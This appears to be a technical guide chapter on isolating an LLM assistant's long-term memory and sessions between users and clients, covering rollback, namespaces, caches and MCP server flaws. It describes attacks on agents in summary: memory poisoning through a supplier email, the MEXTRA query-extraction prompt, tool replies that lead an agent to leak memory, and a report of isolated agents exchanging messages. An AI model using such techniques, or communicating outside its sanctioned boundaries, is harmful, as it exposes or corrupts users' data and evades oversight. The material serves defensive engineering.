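An operator sometimes needs to restore an old copy. Suppose the assistant saved a false account number for Acorn on 3 November and an administrator discovers it on the 20th. She can restore the assistant's memory from 2 November. A freshness check should refuse the same restore when a thief attempts it, so she has to use an authorised rollback that saves the old contents as a new version.

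One advantage of a full rewind over deleting the false entry and everything derived from it is that a rewind requires only a date. It works even if the parent links are incomplete or the poison looks harmless. *memorywire* includes tests in which an attacker's instruction was part of a legitimate memory from a trusted source, and no automatic method removed the instruction without also destroying the legitimate fact. A rewind also removes both, along with everything else North's staff taught the assistant in those 17 days.

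Selective repair keeps more entries than a rewind but can leave the problem in place. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* compares a method that follows recorded dependencies with one in which a language model decides what to repair. In 150 test cases, the dependency method corrected the failed answer 85.3% of the time, against 77.3% for the other method, and kept all the harmless memories. But when the agent used the repaired memory again, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases with the dependency method and 12.1% with the other. For a false bank account, it may be better to rewind and have the administrator restore the useful entries one by one.

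Before she starts, the administrator should stop the assistant from retrieving the poisoned entries and keep a copy of them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends this order because deleting first destroys the evidence of what happened. It also recommends that a rollback cover other places, including summaries, search indexes, learned skills and cached plans. Checkpoints belong on that list too, because if Ana's open thread still contains the false number in its messages, the assistant could save that number to the clean memory the next day.

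A rewind can also undo security decisions. If on 10 November North withdrew a former employee's right to approve payments, a copy of the memory saved on 2 November still lists him as an approver. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, warns that recovery can restore revoked permissions and repeat payments already made. Of the 435 works it covers, only 27 offer any way to roll back. The assistant should read permissions from North's current staff records, not from its memory.

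Restoring the memory doesn't bring back money the assistant has already sent to the false account. The administrator has to find those payments in the bank's records and ask the bank to recover them. She should export the assistant's log of payments before restoring the memory, because the version from 2 November has no record of them.

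## Dividing long-term memory by user and organisation

When the administrator rewinds North's memory, South's entries must not change, so the store must distinguish the two clients' entries. Many memory stores divide their entries into namespaces, whose names often look like folder paths. The accounts assistant could keep Ana's preferences under north/ana/preferences and facts for her whole firm under north/shared.

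A path only gives an entry's location. If Ben's browser requests north/ana/preferences and the server returns whatever is there, the namespace organises the entries without protecting them. Protection requires *authorisation*, a check on whether this person may perform this operation on this entry. *Authentication* only establishes who the person is, so a server can identify Ben correctly and still give him Ana's entries if no code compares his name with the one in the path.

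### Who chooses the namespace

The server should work out the namespace from a verified login. When Ben signs in, an identity provider checks his password and issues a *token*, a signed record containing a permanent identifier for him. The server checks the signature, looks up the identifier in its customer records, finds that he works at South and limits his searches to south/ben and south/shared.

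If the browser sent the tenant's name as a request parameter instead, Ben could change "south" to "north" before sending it. The signature on his token wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't cover the parameter.

The model shouldn't choose the user or tenant either. If the search tool had a field for the user's name, the model would fill it in after reading Ben's messages and his suppliers' emails. Ben could write that he is covering for Ana this week, and the model might accept that. The model can safely choose a topic within Ben's own partition, because a wrong choice there gives him a poor answer but doesn't expose anyone else's data.

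Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe how their memory service, MemClaw, identifies agents. An agent can have its own credential, which the server uses to identify the caller. If the caller also puts an agent's name in the request, the server removes the name.

Many companies have one backend program call the memory service for all their users. Requests for Ana and Ben then reach the service from the same caller, so the backend has to either pass on the user's token with each request or check the user's rights itself.

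### One read and one write

Suppose Ben asks the assistant what discount stationery suppliers usually give:

1. The server verifies Ben's token and finds that he works at South.
2. The model calls the memory search tool, which accepts a question and a topic but has no field for a user or tenant.
3. Ordinary code adds the namespaces that Ben may read, south/ben and south/shared.
4. The store searches only those namespaces and returns the entries closest in meaning to the question.
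5. Before the entries enter the context window, the code compares the owner recorded on each one with Ben's login and discards any that don't match.

The last step should never find anything to discard. If it does, an earlier step has a fault and the operator needs an alert.

Now suppose Ana mentions that Acorn delivers on Thursdays:

1. The server verifies Ana's token and finds that she works at North.
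2. The model proposes the text of a new entry and suggests sharing it with the firm.
3. Ordinary code fills in the tenant and owner from her login and saves the entry under north/ana.
4. The code checks whether Ana may write to north/shared, asks her to confirm, and only then puts a copy there.

Updates and deletions need a separate ownership check because they usually identify an entry by its ID, not its namespace. The safest way is to include the owner in the database command, such as "delete entry 5120 if it belongs to Ana". The review screen in *memorywire*, where a person approves, rejects or merges an agent's memories, does this, so someone reviewing one agent's memories can't change another agent's by guessing IDs. The screen also returns the same vague error for every mismatch, so a failed guess doesn't reveal whether the entry exists. But all its operators share one access token,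 so the check can't distinguish between them.

### Before the search, after it, or in the database

Software can filter entries before the search, so that the store compares Ben's question only with entries he may read. It can also filter after the search, in which case the store finds the closest entries in the whole pool and the software then removes other people's entries from the results.

Filtering after the search can leave Ben with no results. Suppose the pool has 900 entries from North and 100 from South, and the search returns the 10 closest to his question. If closeness were unrelated to ownership, all 10 would come from North about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). Retrieving more entries makes this less likely but slows each search.

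Giving each tenant a separate index removes the shared pool. The software picks South's index from Ben's login and searches only that index. *Row-level rules* keep the pool but move the filter into the database. The operator writes a rule once, such as requiring an entry's tenant to match the tenant set for the current connection, and the database applies it to every query.

Partitioning the memory store, filtering by owner and checking the owner of each returned entry can all stop leaks between users. Lin and colleagues report that each did so in MemLeak, a set of experiments with synthetic users. The designs differ more in what happens when a developer forgets the filter in one query.

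| Design | Result of one forgotten filter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | Ben gets the closest entries from any client | Every query in the program needs the filter |
| Filter after the search | Ben gets the closest entries from any client | Even when it works, few of Ben's entries may remain |
| Separate index per tenant | Ben gets his colleagues' entries but none of North's | Opening the wrong index exposes a whole client |
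| Row-level rules | The database still applies its rule | Administrator accounts often bypass the rules |

Row-level rules also work only if the database connection is set to the right tenant. Programs often reuse connections, so if the code doesn't reset the tenant after Ana's request, Ben's query could run under her tenant, North. A search index outside the database needs separate protection.

Memory systems sometimes omit the filter that limits a search to the memories the requester is allowed to see. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a memory system called AgentMemory failed a test of isolation between users. A later issue report found that its shared search function left out the filter for the requesting agent. *AIM* (2026), a design for memory shared among several users and agents, enforces access in the index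 so that isolation doesn't depend on each query.

For the accounts assistant, the best arrangement is one index per client, a filter by user within each index, and the ownership check before entries reach the model. If a query omitted the filter, the ownership check would still keep other users' entries from reaching the model.

### When org/12 also matches org/123

Suppose the operator numbers its clients and allows client 12 to read every namespace that begins with /org/12. The check compares characters and ignores where each name ends, so it also matches /org/123/suppliers and lets client 12 read client 123's memories.

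A closing slash fixes this:

| Rule | /org/12/suppliers | /org/123/suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with /org/12 | Allowed | Allowed by mistake |
| Begins with /org/12/ | Allowed | Refused |

For this reason, AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory*, which documents a storage service for agents from Amazon's cloud business, recommends starting and ending a namespace with a slash, as in /actors/alice/ instead of /actors/alice.

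The error is easy to miss in testing because a rule for /org/1 matches only client 1 while an operator has nine clients or fewer. When a tenth joins, client 1 can read the new client's memories, even though nobody has changed the code.

The names inserted into a path can cause a similar problem. If users pick their own identifiers, one containing a slash adds a level to the path, which may then match a different rule. The operator can avoid this by assigning random identifiers without slashes, or by comparing paths part by part, so that "12" matches only "12".

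### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory and LangGraph

In AgentCore Memory, a developer writes a namespace template with variables such as the user, whom AWS calls the actor, and the session. When the service extracts a long-term memory from a conversation, it fills in the variables and saves the memory at the resulting path. A template that includes the session keeps each session's memories separate. One that ends with the actor lets all of a user's sessions share memories, and a template of a single slash puts every user's memories together.

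Developers can also define up to five custom variables, such as tenant or team, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports flexible namespace variables* (2026). The program that records the conversation supplies their values. If that program takes the tenant from a request parameter, Ben can save entries into North's memory.

The access check is a separate feature. AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory* describes a gateway that authenticates the caller and compares each request with the operator's rules before passing it on. It refuses anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides one that permits it. The main rule for isolating users is

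$$\text{actorId in the request} = \text{sub in the token},$$

where "sub" is the standard field for the user's identifier. If a faulty program asks for Ana's events with Ben's token, the two values differ and the gateway refuses. A rule can also compare the requested namespace with a path in the token.

These rules don't cover every request. A request to fetch one memory by its identifier has no actor or namespace to compare with the token, so an operator who permits it has to check the owner some other way. The rules also can't govern operations that create, update or delete memories in batches, which the operator can only allow or block entirely through Amazon's general permission system. The gateway also has a mode that logs violations without blocking them, which is useful for testing but dangerous if the operator forgets to turn it off.

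Programs that bypass the gateway must be restricted in other ways. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* reports Unit 42's finding that AgentCore's starter toolkit created permissions so broad that any agent in an AWS account could read and poison the memory of every other agent there, even if the developer had named the namespaces carefully.

LangGraph leaves more of this to the developer. As LangChain describes it, a store holds whatever data the application defines, and the agent's steps or other application code read and write it. That code supplies the namespace, so it must also ensure that the namespace belongs to the person asking. In the accounts assistant, one small function should build the namespace from the login and be the only code that calls the store. The developer should also create test clients 12 and 123 to confirm that the chosen database keeps their data separate.

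### A lookup that checked only the tenant

MemClaw had the kind of fault that a second route to the same data can cause. It groups agents into *fleets* within a tenant. Agents may read only their own fleet's memories unless they have a higher trust level, which lets them read across fleets.

When Margalit and colleagues tested the live service on 30 May 2026, a low-trust agent in one fleet used a memory's identifier to fetch it from another fleet. The server had identified the agent correctly and had the information it needed to refuse the request. But the code for this kind of lookup compared only the tenants and ignored the agent's fleet and trust level.

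The flaw exposed memories only within a single client, and only to a caller who knew the memory's identifier. In the accounts assistant, it would let a sales clerk at North read a payroll memory if he found its identifier in a log or a shared link, but it wouldn't help Ben. The service's operators fixed the flaw the next day. In a repeat test, the server refused all 36 attempts by low-trust agents to read across fleets and allowed all 36 by agents with the higher trust level.

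The search function returned a memory from outside the requested scope in 72 of 164 searches (43.9%), and it missed 4 of the 28 memories it should have found. These searches used a credential valid for the whole tenant, so the 43.9% figure doesn't measure how often an agent with a restricted credential could retrieve memories from outside its scope. In another test on the same service, 80 searches by agents from other fleets returned nothing those agents shouldn't have seen.

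Margalit and colleagues built both the service and the test, and they published results unfavourable to their product. Their experience shows why an operator should use two accounts that should not see each other's data to test every way of reaching an entry, including search, lookup by identifier, export and the administrator's screens.

### What questions can draw out of a shared store

If a store has no boundary between users, an ordinary user can extract other people's entries by asking for them. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this with an attack called MEXTRA. As in the MINJA experiments, the target agents reuse past queries as worked examples, and the attacker can only send queries. Here, the attacker tries to collect stored queries rather than plant new ones.

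Each attack message has two parts. The first says that the user has lost the earlier example queries, which directs the model to the retrieved memories instead of its other instructions. The second asks for those queries in a form the agent can produce. For example, it asks a shopping agent that can only search and click to type them into the search box.

The researchers loaded 200 queries into each of two agents running on GPT-4o and sent 30 attack messages. They recovered 50 queries from a hospital-records agent and 26 from a shopping agent. The hospital agent retrieves four stored queries at a time, so 30 messages could have recovered at most 120, and the attack obtained 42% of that maximum. Without the second part of the message, the number recovered from the shopping agent fell to 6.

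The search method strongly affected how many queries the attack recovered. The hospital agent normally matched queries by *edit distance*, the number of characters that must change to turn one text into another. When it compared meanings instead, the same number of attack messages recovered 20 queries rather than 50. With 50 messages, agents using edit distance leaked more than 30% of their stored queries, while those comparing meanings leaked more than 10%. Larger memories and more results per search also increased the number recovered.

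These agents didn't separate users at all, so the results show what can leak from an undivided store but don't test whether a partition would prevent the leaks. With an enforced namespace, the same messages from Ben would return only his own entries and those shared within his firm. They could still expose a colleague's notes if the assistant had saved those notes in south/shared by mistake.

A later study, *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack that gets around isolation without involving another user. The attacker controls an outside tool that the victim's agent uses. The tool's replies lead the agent to search the victim's own memory and include the results in its next calls to the tool. On simulated agents running GPT-5-mini, the attack recovered 47.0% of the records after the victim had used the tool 20 times, and 80.0% with no limit on uses. Every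 search was authorised because the agent was working for the memory's owner. To stop the attack, the operator has to restrict which memories the agent may send to each tool.

### Memories that a team shares on purpose

If users' memories are completely separate, each of Ana's colleagues has to teach the assistant the same facts about Acorn. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each user a private store and adding a shared one. Every entry has a permanent record of who contributed it, which agents wrote it and which resources they used, such as files or databases.

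Let $\mathcal{A}(m)$ be the agents that contributed to entry $m$ and $\mathcal{R}(m)$ the resources they used. Let $\mathcal{A}(u,t)$ be the agents that user $u$ may use at time $t$, and $\mathcal{R}(a,t)$ the resources that agent $a$ may access then. When agent $a$ works for user $u$, it may read

$$\mathcal{M}(u,a,t) = \{\, m : \mathcal{A}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(u,t) \ \text{ and } \ \mathcal{R}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(a,t) \,\}.$$

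Suppose North has an invoice agent and a payroll agent. The payroll agent uses the payroll file to write a note saying that overtime will delay supplier payments in March. Ana is allowed to use only the invoice agent, so the first condition hides the note from her. If North later lets her use both agents, the first condition no longer blocks her, but the invoice agent still can't show her the note because it has no access to the payroll file.

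The rule applies the permissions in force when a memory is read. If North withdraws Ana's access to the payroll agent, she also loses access to the memories that came from it, and no one has to edit them.

However, the formula doesn't include the owner or the tenant. On its own, it would allow Ben to read an entry about North if both clients used the same invoice agent and the entry came from a resource open to both, such as a public company register. The software therefore has to apply the tenant boundary first, then limit private entries to their owner, and use the formula only for the entries that remain.

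Teams can also limit what a shared memory stores. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a team workspace that stores task settings, data and tool configurations, and finished work, but never conversations or the model's reasoning. Each member's login determines their role. Owners control everything, stewards can edit, and viewers can use the workspace but can't change the original.

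AIM has a model classify entries as private or shared, which is difficult because people disagree about what is private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) accounts for this disagreement in a test that uses individual survey answers to mark the same kind of fact as private for one user and not for another. The test hides such facts in ordinary project files, such as a half-completed loan application, and checks whether they reach another user's memory store. An assistant can avoid many of these judgements by keeping every entry private until its owner chooses to share it.

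### Contamination without an attacker

A shared entry can cause errors even when the person who wrote it did nothing wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, give the example of a hospital user who asks how many patients there were last year and explains that by "last year" they mean the past 12 months. The agent saves the exchange. Another user later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets a wrong count with no sign that the agent used someone else's definition.

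They tested three kinds of habit that can spread this way. A *semantic* habit is a way of interpreting a term, such as "last year". A *transformation* habit is a way of processing results, such as rounding costs to whole numbers. A *procedural* habit is a way of doing the task, such as counting each patient once when the next user wants the total number of visits. The table shows how often the earlier exchange changed the later user's result. The first two datasets are hospital records, which an agent queries by writing code. The third is a Slack workspace where the agent sees the whole shared conversation.

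| Kind of habit | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Transformation | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| Procedural | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| All three together | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

GPT-4o, the model used in all the tests, often failed to notice when one person's habit didn't suit another person. The researchers wrote the habits by hand and chose later tasks related to them, so these figures don't measure how often contamination happens in an ordinary office.

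The researchers then had a model rewrite each exchange before saving it, removing personal habits and keeping reusable facts. If it couldn't separate the two, the software saved nothing. This reduced contamination from 57% to 6% on Slack but only from 71% to 33% on eICU. The hospital agent's memories include program code, and a rounding rule can remain in the code after the model has rewritten the text around it.

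Labelling each preference with its owner doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the software added these labels and instructed the agent to prioritise the current user's preferences. Agents still sometimes followed another user's coding rules, or acted on someone else's preference for hot drinks or business-class flights. For the accounts assistant, it's safer to store facts about suppliers in north/shared and never retrieve a colleague's preferences when working for Ana.

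### Summaries, leavers and deletion requests

Some entries don't fit into a single person's namespace. Suppose the assistant writes a summary from Ana's notes and those of a payroll clerk. Ana and the finance manager may read the first set, while the clerk and the manager may read the second. If Ana could read the summary, she might learn something from the clerk's notes. The summary should therefore be open only to people who may read everything that went into it:

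$$\text{readers}(c) = \bigcap_{p \in P(c)} \text{readers}(p),$$

where $P(c)$ is the set of entries used to write $c$. Here only the manager qualifies. The software then has to save the summary in a namespace that she alone can read, because a copy in north/shared would open it to everyone.

No user is allowed to read notes from both North and South, so the assistant shouldn't write a summary that combines them. Even without the clients' names, the summary can still reveal one client's information. If the assistant tells Ben that its two clients get an average discount of 10% from Acorn, and Ben knows that South gets 8%, he can work out that North gets 12% ($2 \times 10 - 8 = 12$).

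When an employee leaves, the memories stored for her contain both company facts and personal notes. If North only blocks Ana's login, nobody can use what she taught the assistant about suppliers, but if her successor receives all of north/ana, he also gets notes she never meant to share. Separating the two is easier if the assistant has saved company facts in north/shared from the start. An authorised person should review the entries left in north/ana and move any company facts one at a time. MemClaw limits such transfers to agents with its highest trust level.

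The operator should also never reuse an identifier. If North hires another Ana and the software gives her the old identifier, she gains access to the memories stored for the first Ana. The server must check that the user still works at North too, because a token's signature may remain valid after North dismisses its owner.

Deletion requests can miss information copied to other namespaces. Suppose Ana tells the assistant that she is having an operation in May. It saves a note under north/ana and writes in north/shared that her manager will approve payments while she is in hospital. If she later asks it to forget her health information, deleting the note under north/ana leaves the mention of hospital in the shared entry. The software has to find that entry through the record of which entries came from which. It can then rewrite the entry to say only that the manager approves payments in May.

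Margalit and colleagues tested such records in MemClaw by saving 50 chains of four linked memories, and the service returned every chain complete and with the right authors. But their test program wrote the links itself. An agent that fails to record a link leaves an entry that a deletion will miss.

The operator should also delete the entry's embedding and then ask the assistant questions that the deleted information would have answered. *GateMem* (2026) tests agents similarly, using 2,218 hidden checks in 91 long conversations among several people. The checks test whether the agent remains useful, respects access limits and stops revealing information after a deletion request. These three goals were in tension across the systems it tested. Backups need a separate plan because destroying North's encryption key would remove everyone's memories, not just Ana's.

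### Poison in the right namespace

If Acorn's email causes the assistant to save a false account number while working for Ana, the entry goes into north/ana with Ana as its owner. When she prepares the next payments, her login entitles her to read it, so the ownership check passes. For the same reason, giving each user a separate memory didn't stop Unit 42's attack on its travel assistant.

A namespace does limit how far a poisoned entry can spread. A false entry in north/ana can't reach Ben, and an attack like MINJA, in which one user plants examples for another by asking the agent questions, fails if the two users share no memory. Shared memory removes some of that protection, since a supplier's claim copied to north/shared would reach everyone who makes payments at North. The assistant should keep entries from outside sources out of north/shared until someone at North has checked them.

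## Keeping one session's data out of another

A namespace determines which stored entries Ana's session can read, but it doesn't control the running program that answers her. That program may have been working for Ben a second earlier, so his invoice could still be in a variable, his payment file in a shared folder, or his bank login in the browser.

A simple test defines *session isolation*: if only Ben's private data changes, nothing that Ana can observe should change, apart from what the system shares on purpose. Let $a$ be Ana's own data and requests, $b$ Ben's private data, $s$ the material that both may use, and $O_A$ everything Ana can observe. Then for any two versions of Ben's data, $b$ and $b'$,

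$$O_A(a, b, s) = O_A(a, b', s).$$

Two sessions are fully isolated if changing the data in one never affects the results of the other. Computer scientists call this property *noninterference*, a term Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so in practice the operator runs the second session many times with and without the change and compares how often each result occurs.

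To run the test, the operator sets up two copies of the accounts assistant that differ only in the discount Acorn gives South, which is 8% in one and 23% in the other. A script then sends both copies the same requests under Ana's login and compares the replies, payments, error messages and response times. A consistent difference reveals a leak, but finding none doesn't rule one out, because the script may not have tried the request that leaks.

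The test catches some leaks that are easy to overlook. Suppose Ana tries to save a file as "south-redundancies.csv" and gets an error because a file with that name already exists. She can't open Ben's file, but she has learned that it exists. A price list that the operator publishes to both clients is part of $s$, so a change to it doesn't count as a leak.

Slowdowns from shared load are harder to judge. If Ben uploads a huge file and Ana's replies slow down, the system strictly speaking fails the test, because the size of his file is private. Most operators can't remove every such effect from shared hardware, but they can limit how much of a machine one session may use.

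Ana's sessions share her long-term memory by design, so isolating them from Ben's doesn't stop a poisoned entry from spreading from one of her sessions to the next.

### What a session boundary has to cut

| What sessions might share | How Ben's data could reach Ana | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Process memory | A variable still holds Ben's last invoice when Ana's request starts | Keep user data out of variables that outlive a request |
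| Temporary files | The assistant lists a shared folder and finds Ben's payment file | Create a folder for each session and delete it afterwards |
| Browser profile | The assistant's browser is still logged in to South's bank | Start each session with an empty profile |
| Credentials | A tool uses the last access token it loaded, which was Ben's | Issue a short-lived token for each session |
| Tool-server connections | The reply to Ben's request arrives on Ana's connection | Separate the connections and check who owns each reply |
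| Response cache | Ana asks the same question as Ben and gets his saved answer | Look up answers by tenant and user as well as by question |
| Model cache | Ana's reply starts sooner because Ben recently sent the same text | Separate the caches |

A *response cache* saves complete answers so that the software can reuse them. If Ben asks "What do we owe Acorn?" and Ana later asks the same question, a cache that matches on the question alone gives her Ben's answer, which is the balance for South. Some caches also match questions with similar meanings, which makes this mix-up more likely.

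Tool servers can cause the same fault. A *tool server* gives an agent access to a service such as a calendar or an accounts database, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connections. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), servers must now mark certain results, such as lists of tools and the contents of documents, as "public" or "private". Programs between the agent and the server may keep copies of only the "public" results in a shared cache. If a developer marks North's invoice list "public" by mistake, one of these programs could return it to South.

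### Processes, containers and small virtual machines

Serving all users from one running program, or *process*, uses the fewest computing resources. But isolation then depends on every line of code that handles user data, including code in libraries the developers didn't write.

Giving each session its own process prevents leaks through shared variables, because the operating system stops one process from reading another's memory. But processes that run under the same system account can usually read the same files. A *container* adds a private view of files, processes and the network. All containers on a machine still share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let code escape one container and reach another.

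A *virtual machine* has its own kernel. A *microVM* is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly enough to create one for each session. To cross from one microVM to another, an attacker has to break the software that runs them, which usually exposes less to attack than a full kernel does.

How strongly sessions need to be isolated depends on what the agent can do. A carefully written process shared between sessions may be enough for an assistant that only looks up invoices. If the assistant writes and runs its own code, a supplier's document could influence that code, so the operator needs a boundary between sessions that holds even when the code is hostile.

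Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud, gives each session a microVM with its own processor share, memory and files. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, the service shuts the microVM down and clears its memory after 15 minutes without activity or 8 hours in total, though the operator can change these limits. AWS's *Session management* also describes a separate microVM for each of the agent's browser sessions, with a limit of 500 sessions and session data retained for 30 days.

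This protection delays the first reply, because a new microVM has to start. It can also lose unfinished work. If Ana leaves on Monday without approving the payments, the microVM shuts down 15 minutes later, and anything the assistant kept only in memory or on its temporary disk is lost. The draft list survives only if it was saved in a checkpoint or in the optional storage that persists after a shutdown. That storage also keeps any harmful file that a document led the assistant to save there.

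AgentCore Runtime doesn't check which user a session belongs to. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* leaves that check to the customer's own server. If the server sends Ben's request with Ana's session identifier, the request runs inside Ana's microVM, with her files, and the isolation between microVMs doesn't prevent this.

Any code inside the microVM can also obtain the credentials of the role it runs under. If every session has the same role, and that role can read both clients' file storage, code in North's microVM can fetch South's files without escaping the microVM. Each client should have a role limited to its own data.

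File permissions can't keep agents in the same session out of each other's files. AgentCore's persistent file systems store the permissions a program sets on a file but don't enforce them, because the agent is the only user in the microVM. If the assistant uses one helper agent to read suppliers' emails and another to prepare payments, both can open the same files unless they run in separate sessions.

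AWS has also introduced Runtime Instances, in which several specialised agents can work on one directory of code, tests and documents (InfoQ, 2026). AWS presents this option as a complement to microVMs, but its *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* warns that the security model differs because the machines run in the customer's own account. A shared directory suits several helpers working for Ana, but North's and South's agents should never share one.

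Operators need to test whatever boundary they choose. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages.

### Replies that reached the wrong user

In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library that connected its servers to Redis, a fast data store it used as a cache. The library kept a pool of open connections and reused them for different requests. With Ana and Ben as the users, the fault worked like this:

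1. The server asks the cache for Ben's account details over a pooled connection.
2. The server cancels Ben's request after sending it but before reading the reply.
3. The connection goes back into the pool with Ben's details still waiting to be read.
4. The server uses the same connection for Ana's request and reads Ben's details as the reply.

Usually the leftover data was the wrong type and caused an error, but when the type matched, the server accepted it as valid. The flaw became serious on 20 March, when a change to OpenAI's server caused a spike in cancelled requests.

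The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. The details included names, email addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, but no full card numbers. OpenAI believed that very few people's data was shown to someone else, because another user would have had to open a particular email or account page during those hours.

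Access rules on the database wouldn't have prevented this, because the mix-up happened after the cache had found the right record for Ben. OpenAI patched the library and added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who asked for it. The accounts assistant needs the same check on every reply from a cache or tool server, as well as its check on retrieved memories.

The cause of a later exposure at Asana, which makes project management software, is less clear. In June 2025, Lyons reported in The Register that Asana had launched an MCP server on 1 May, discovered a flaw in it on 4 June and taken it offline from 5 to 17 June. Asana warned customers that the bug could have exposed some of their information to other users of the server (UpGuard, 2025). Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, and lists task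 details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk.

Asana attributed the exposure to its own bug, not to an attack, but Lyons notes that its incident report gave no details of the coding error. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) reports that Asana reset every connection to the server as part of the repair. The reset is weak evidence of a fault in how the server kept connections apart, because companies also reset connections as a precaution.

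GitHub's advisory *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026) explains how an MCP server built with the official TypeScript kit can mix up two clients. It covers two faults, both of which arise when a developer creates an object once and reuses it for every client.

The first concerns the *transport*, the object that sends and receives messages. Each client program numbers its requests from 0. Suppose Ana's program sends request 0, and the transport records that the answer to request 0 should go to her connection. While the server is still working, Ben's program sends its own request 0, which overwrites that record with Ben's connection. When Ana's answer is ready, the transport sends it to Ben. This can happen with any kind of request, as long as two clients are active at once and their request numbers match.

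The second fault is that the server object stores only one current connection, so when Ben connects, his connection replaces Ana's. If a tool is still working on Ana's request, its progress messages and questions can go to Ben. The advisory is inconsistent about final answers. It first states that they reach the right client, but then says that if Ana sends a request on her old connection after Ben has connected, the server misroutes the answer and her program times out.

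The faults affect versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3. Version 1.26.0 raises an error on the unsafe reuse, so a developer notices it at once. The fix is to create a new server object and transport for each request, or for each session if the server keeps sessions.

Both faults are most common in *stateless* servers, which handle each request independently. A developer with no sessions to manage may see no reason to create more than one server object, but that object still holds data between requests.

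### A session identifier is not proof of identity

A server uses a session identifier to find the right conversation, files or microVM. Anyone who learns the identifier can send it, so the server also has to check who is asking.

The official Python kit for MCP servers omitted this check. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), the kit used only the session identifier to route a request to an existing session. If Ben had a valid login of his own and learned Ana's identifier, he could insert messages into her session. This worked regardless of which access token the request carried, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026). Version 1.27.2 fixes the flaw. A similar flaw in the Ruby kit let someone with a valid session identifier take over the victim's stream of live messages and read them, according to GitHub's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026).

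Session identifiers can leak through logs. The older of the two Python transports put them in web addresses, which servers and proxies often record. Some identifiers are also easy to guess. AWS requires at least 33 characters for an AgentCore session identifier, but one of its examples reaches that length by joining a user number and a conversation number with words, so someone who knew the pattern could work out others. A comment beside the example suggests a random identifier instead, which is the better choice, though it gives no protection once it has appeared in a log.

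The server should therefore look up a session by two values. It takes the user, $u$, from the verified login and the identifier, $h$, from the request:

$$\text{session} = \text{lookup}(u, h).$$

If Ben sends Ana's identifier, the server searches for the pair (Ben, Ana's identifier) and finds nothing. AWS warns that AgentCore doesn't verify the user identifier sent in one of its request headers, so the operator's server has to set that identifier from the login.

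The version of MCP announced in July 2026 removed protocol-level sessions and their identifiers so that any copy of a server can handle any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished payment list, creates a *handle* that identifies that data. The model receives the handle in a tool result and passes it back as an ordinary argument in later calls.

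The project's developers regard this as an improvement because the model can see the handle and use it with several tools. But text in the context window can also end up in logs, checkpoints and summaries, and a malicious invoice could contain instructions to repeat the handle. The Model Context Protocol security guidance therefore forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing each handle with the user's identifier from the verified token, expiring handles, and rejecting any handle presented by a different user.

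Removing sessions also meant removing a function that listed running tasks. Without sessions, a server couldn't safely limit the list to the right tasks, according to an earlier announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026).

The same announcement describes how a server can pause to ask a question. It sends the question with its saved state, and the client program returns the answer and the state. In the published example, the server asks whether to delete three files. The saved state is only encoded, and decoding it reveals a step number and the three file names. A client could change those names after the user has agreed. A server that relies on such state should add an authentication tag, bind the state to the user, and check that the user is allowed to delete the files.

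### How a shared prompt cache leaks through response time

Two sessions running on separate machines can still share the same model. Before a language model writes a reply, it processes the prompt as a series of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The intermediate results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 4,000 tokens, the results for those tokens are identical, so the service can save and reuse them, which is called *prompt caching*.

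Ana never sees the saved results, but she can measure the time they save. If a prompt has $n$ tokens and the service finds the first $h$ of them in its cache, the time before the reply begins is roughly

$$T = c + k(n - h),$$

where $c$ covers fixed delays such as the network, and $k$ is the processing time per token. Suppose $c$ is 200 milliseconds, $k$ is 0.1 milliseconds and the prompt has 5,000 tokens. Without a cached match, the reply starts after 700 milliseconds. With a match of 4,800 tokens, it starts after 220.

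A *side channel* leaks information through an observable effect, such as response time, rather than through the data itself. Suppose Ana has a copy of a confidential tender from Acorn and wants to know whether South has received it too. She sends the tender to the assistant and times the reply. A fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent the same text. On a service with thousands of customers, that might not reveal who sent it, but this assistant has only two customers, so it was probably South.

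A direct timing attack works better for checking whether someone used a known document than for reconstructing an unknown one. Ana's guess must match from the first token, so one different word near the beginning makes the rest of the guess useless. Caches usually store tokens in blocks, and a match shorter than a block saves no time. Her own attempt also puts the tender in the cache, which makes her next attempt fast whether or not Ben has used it. She therefore gets only one good measurement before the cached copy expires, and ordinary network delays can spoil it.

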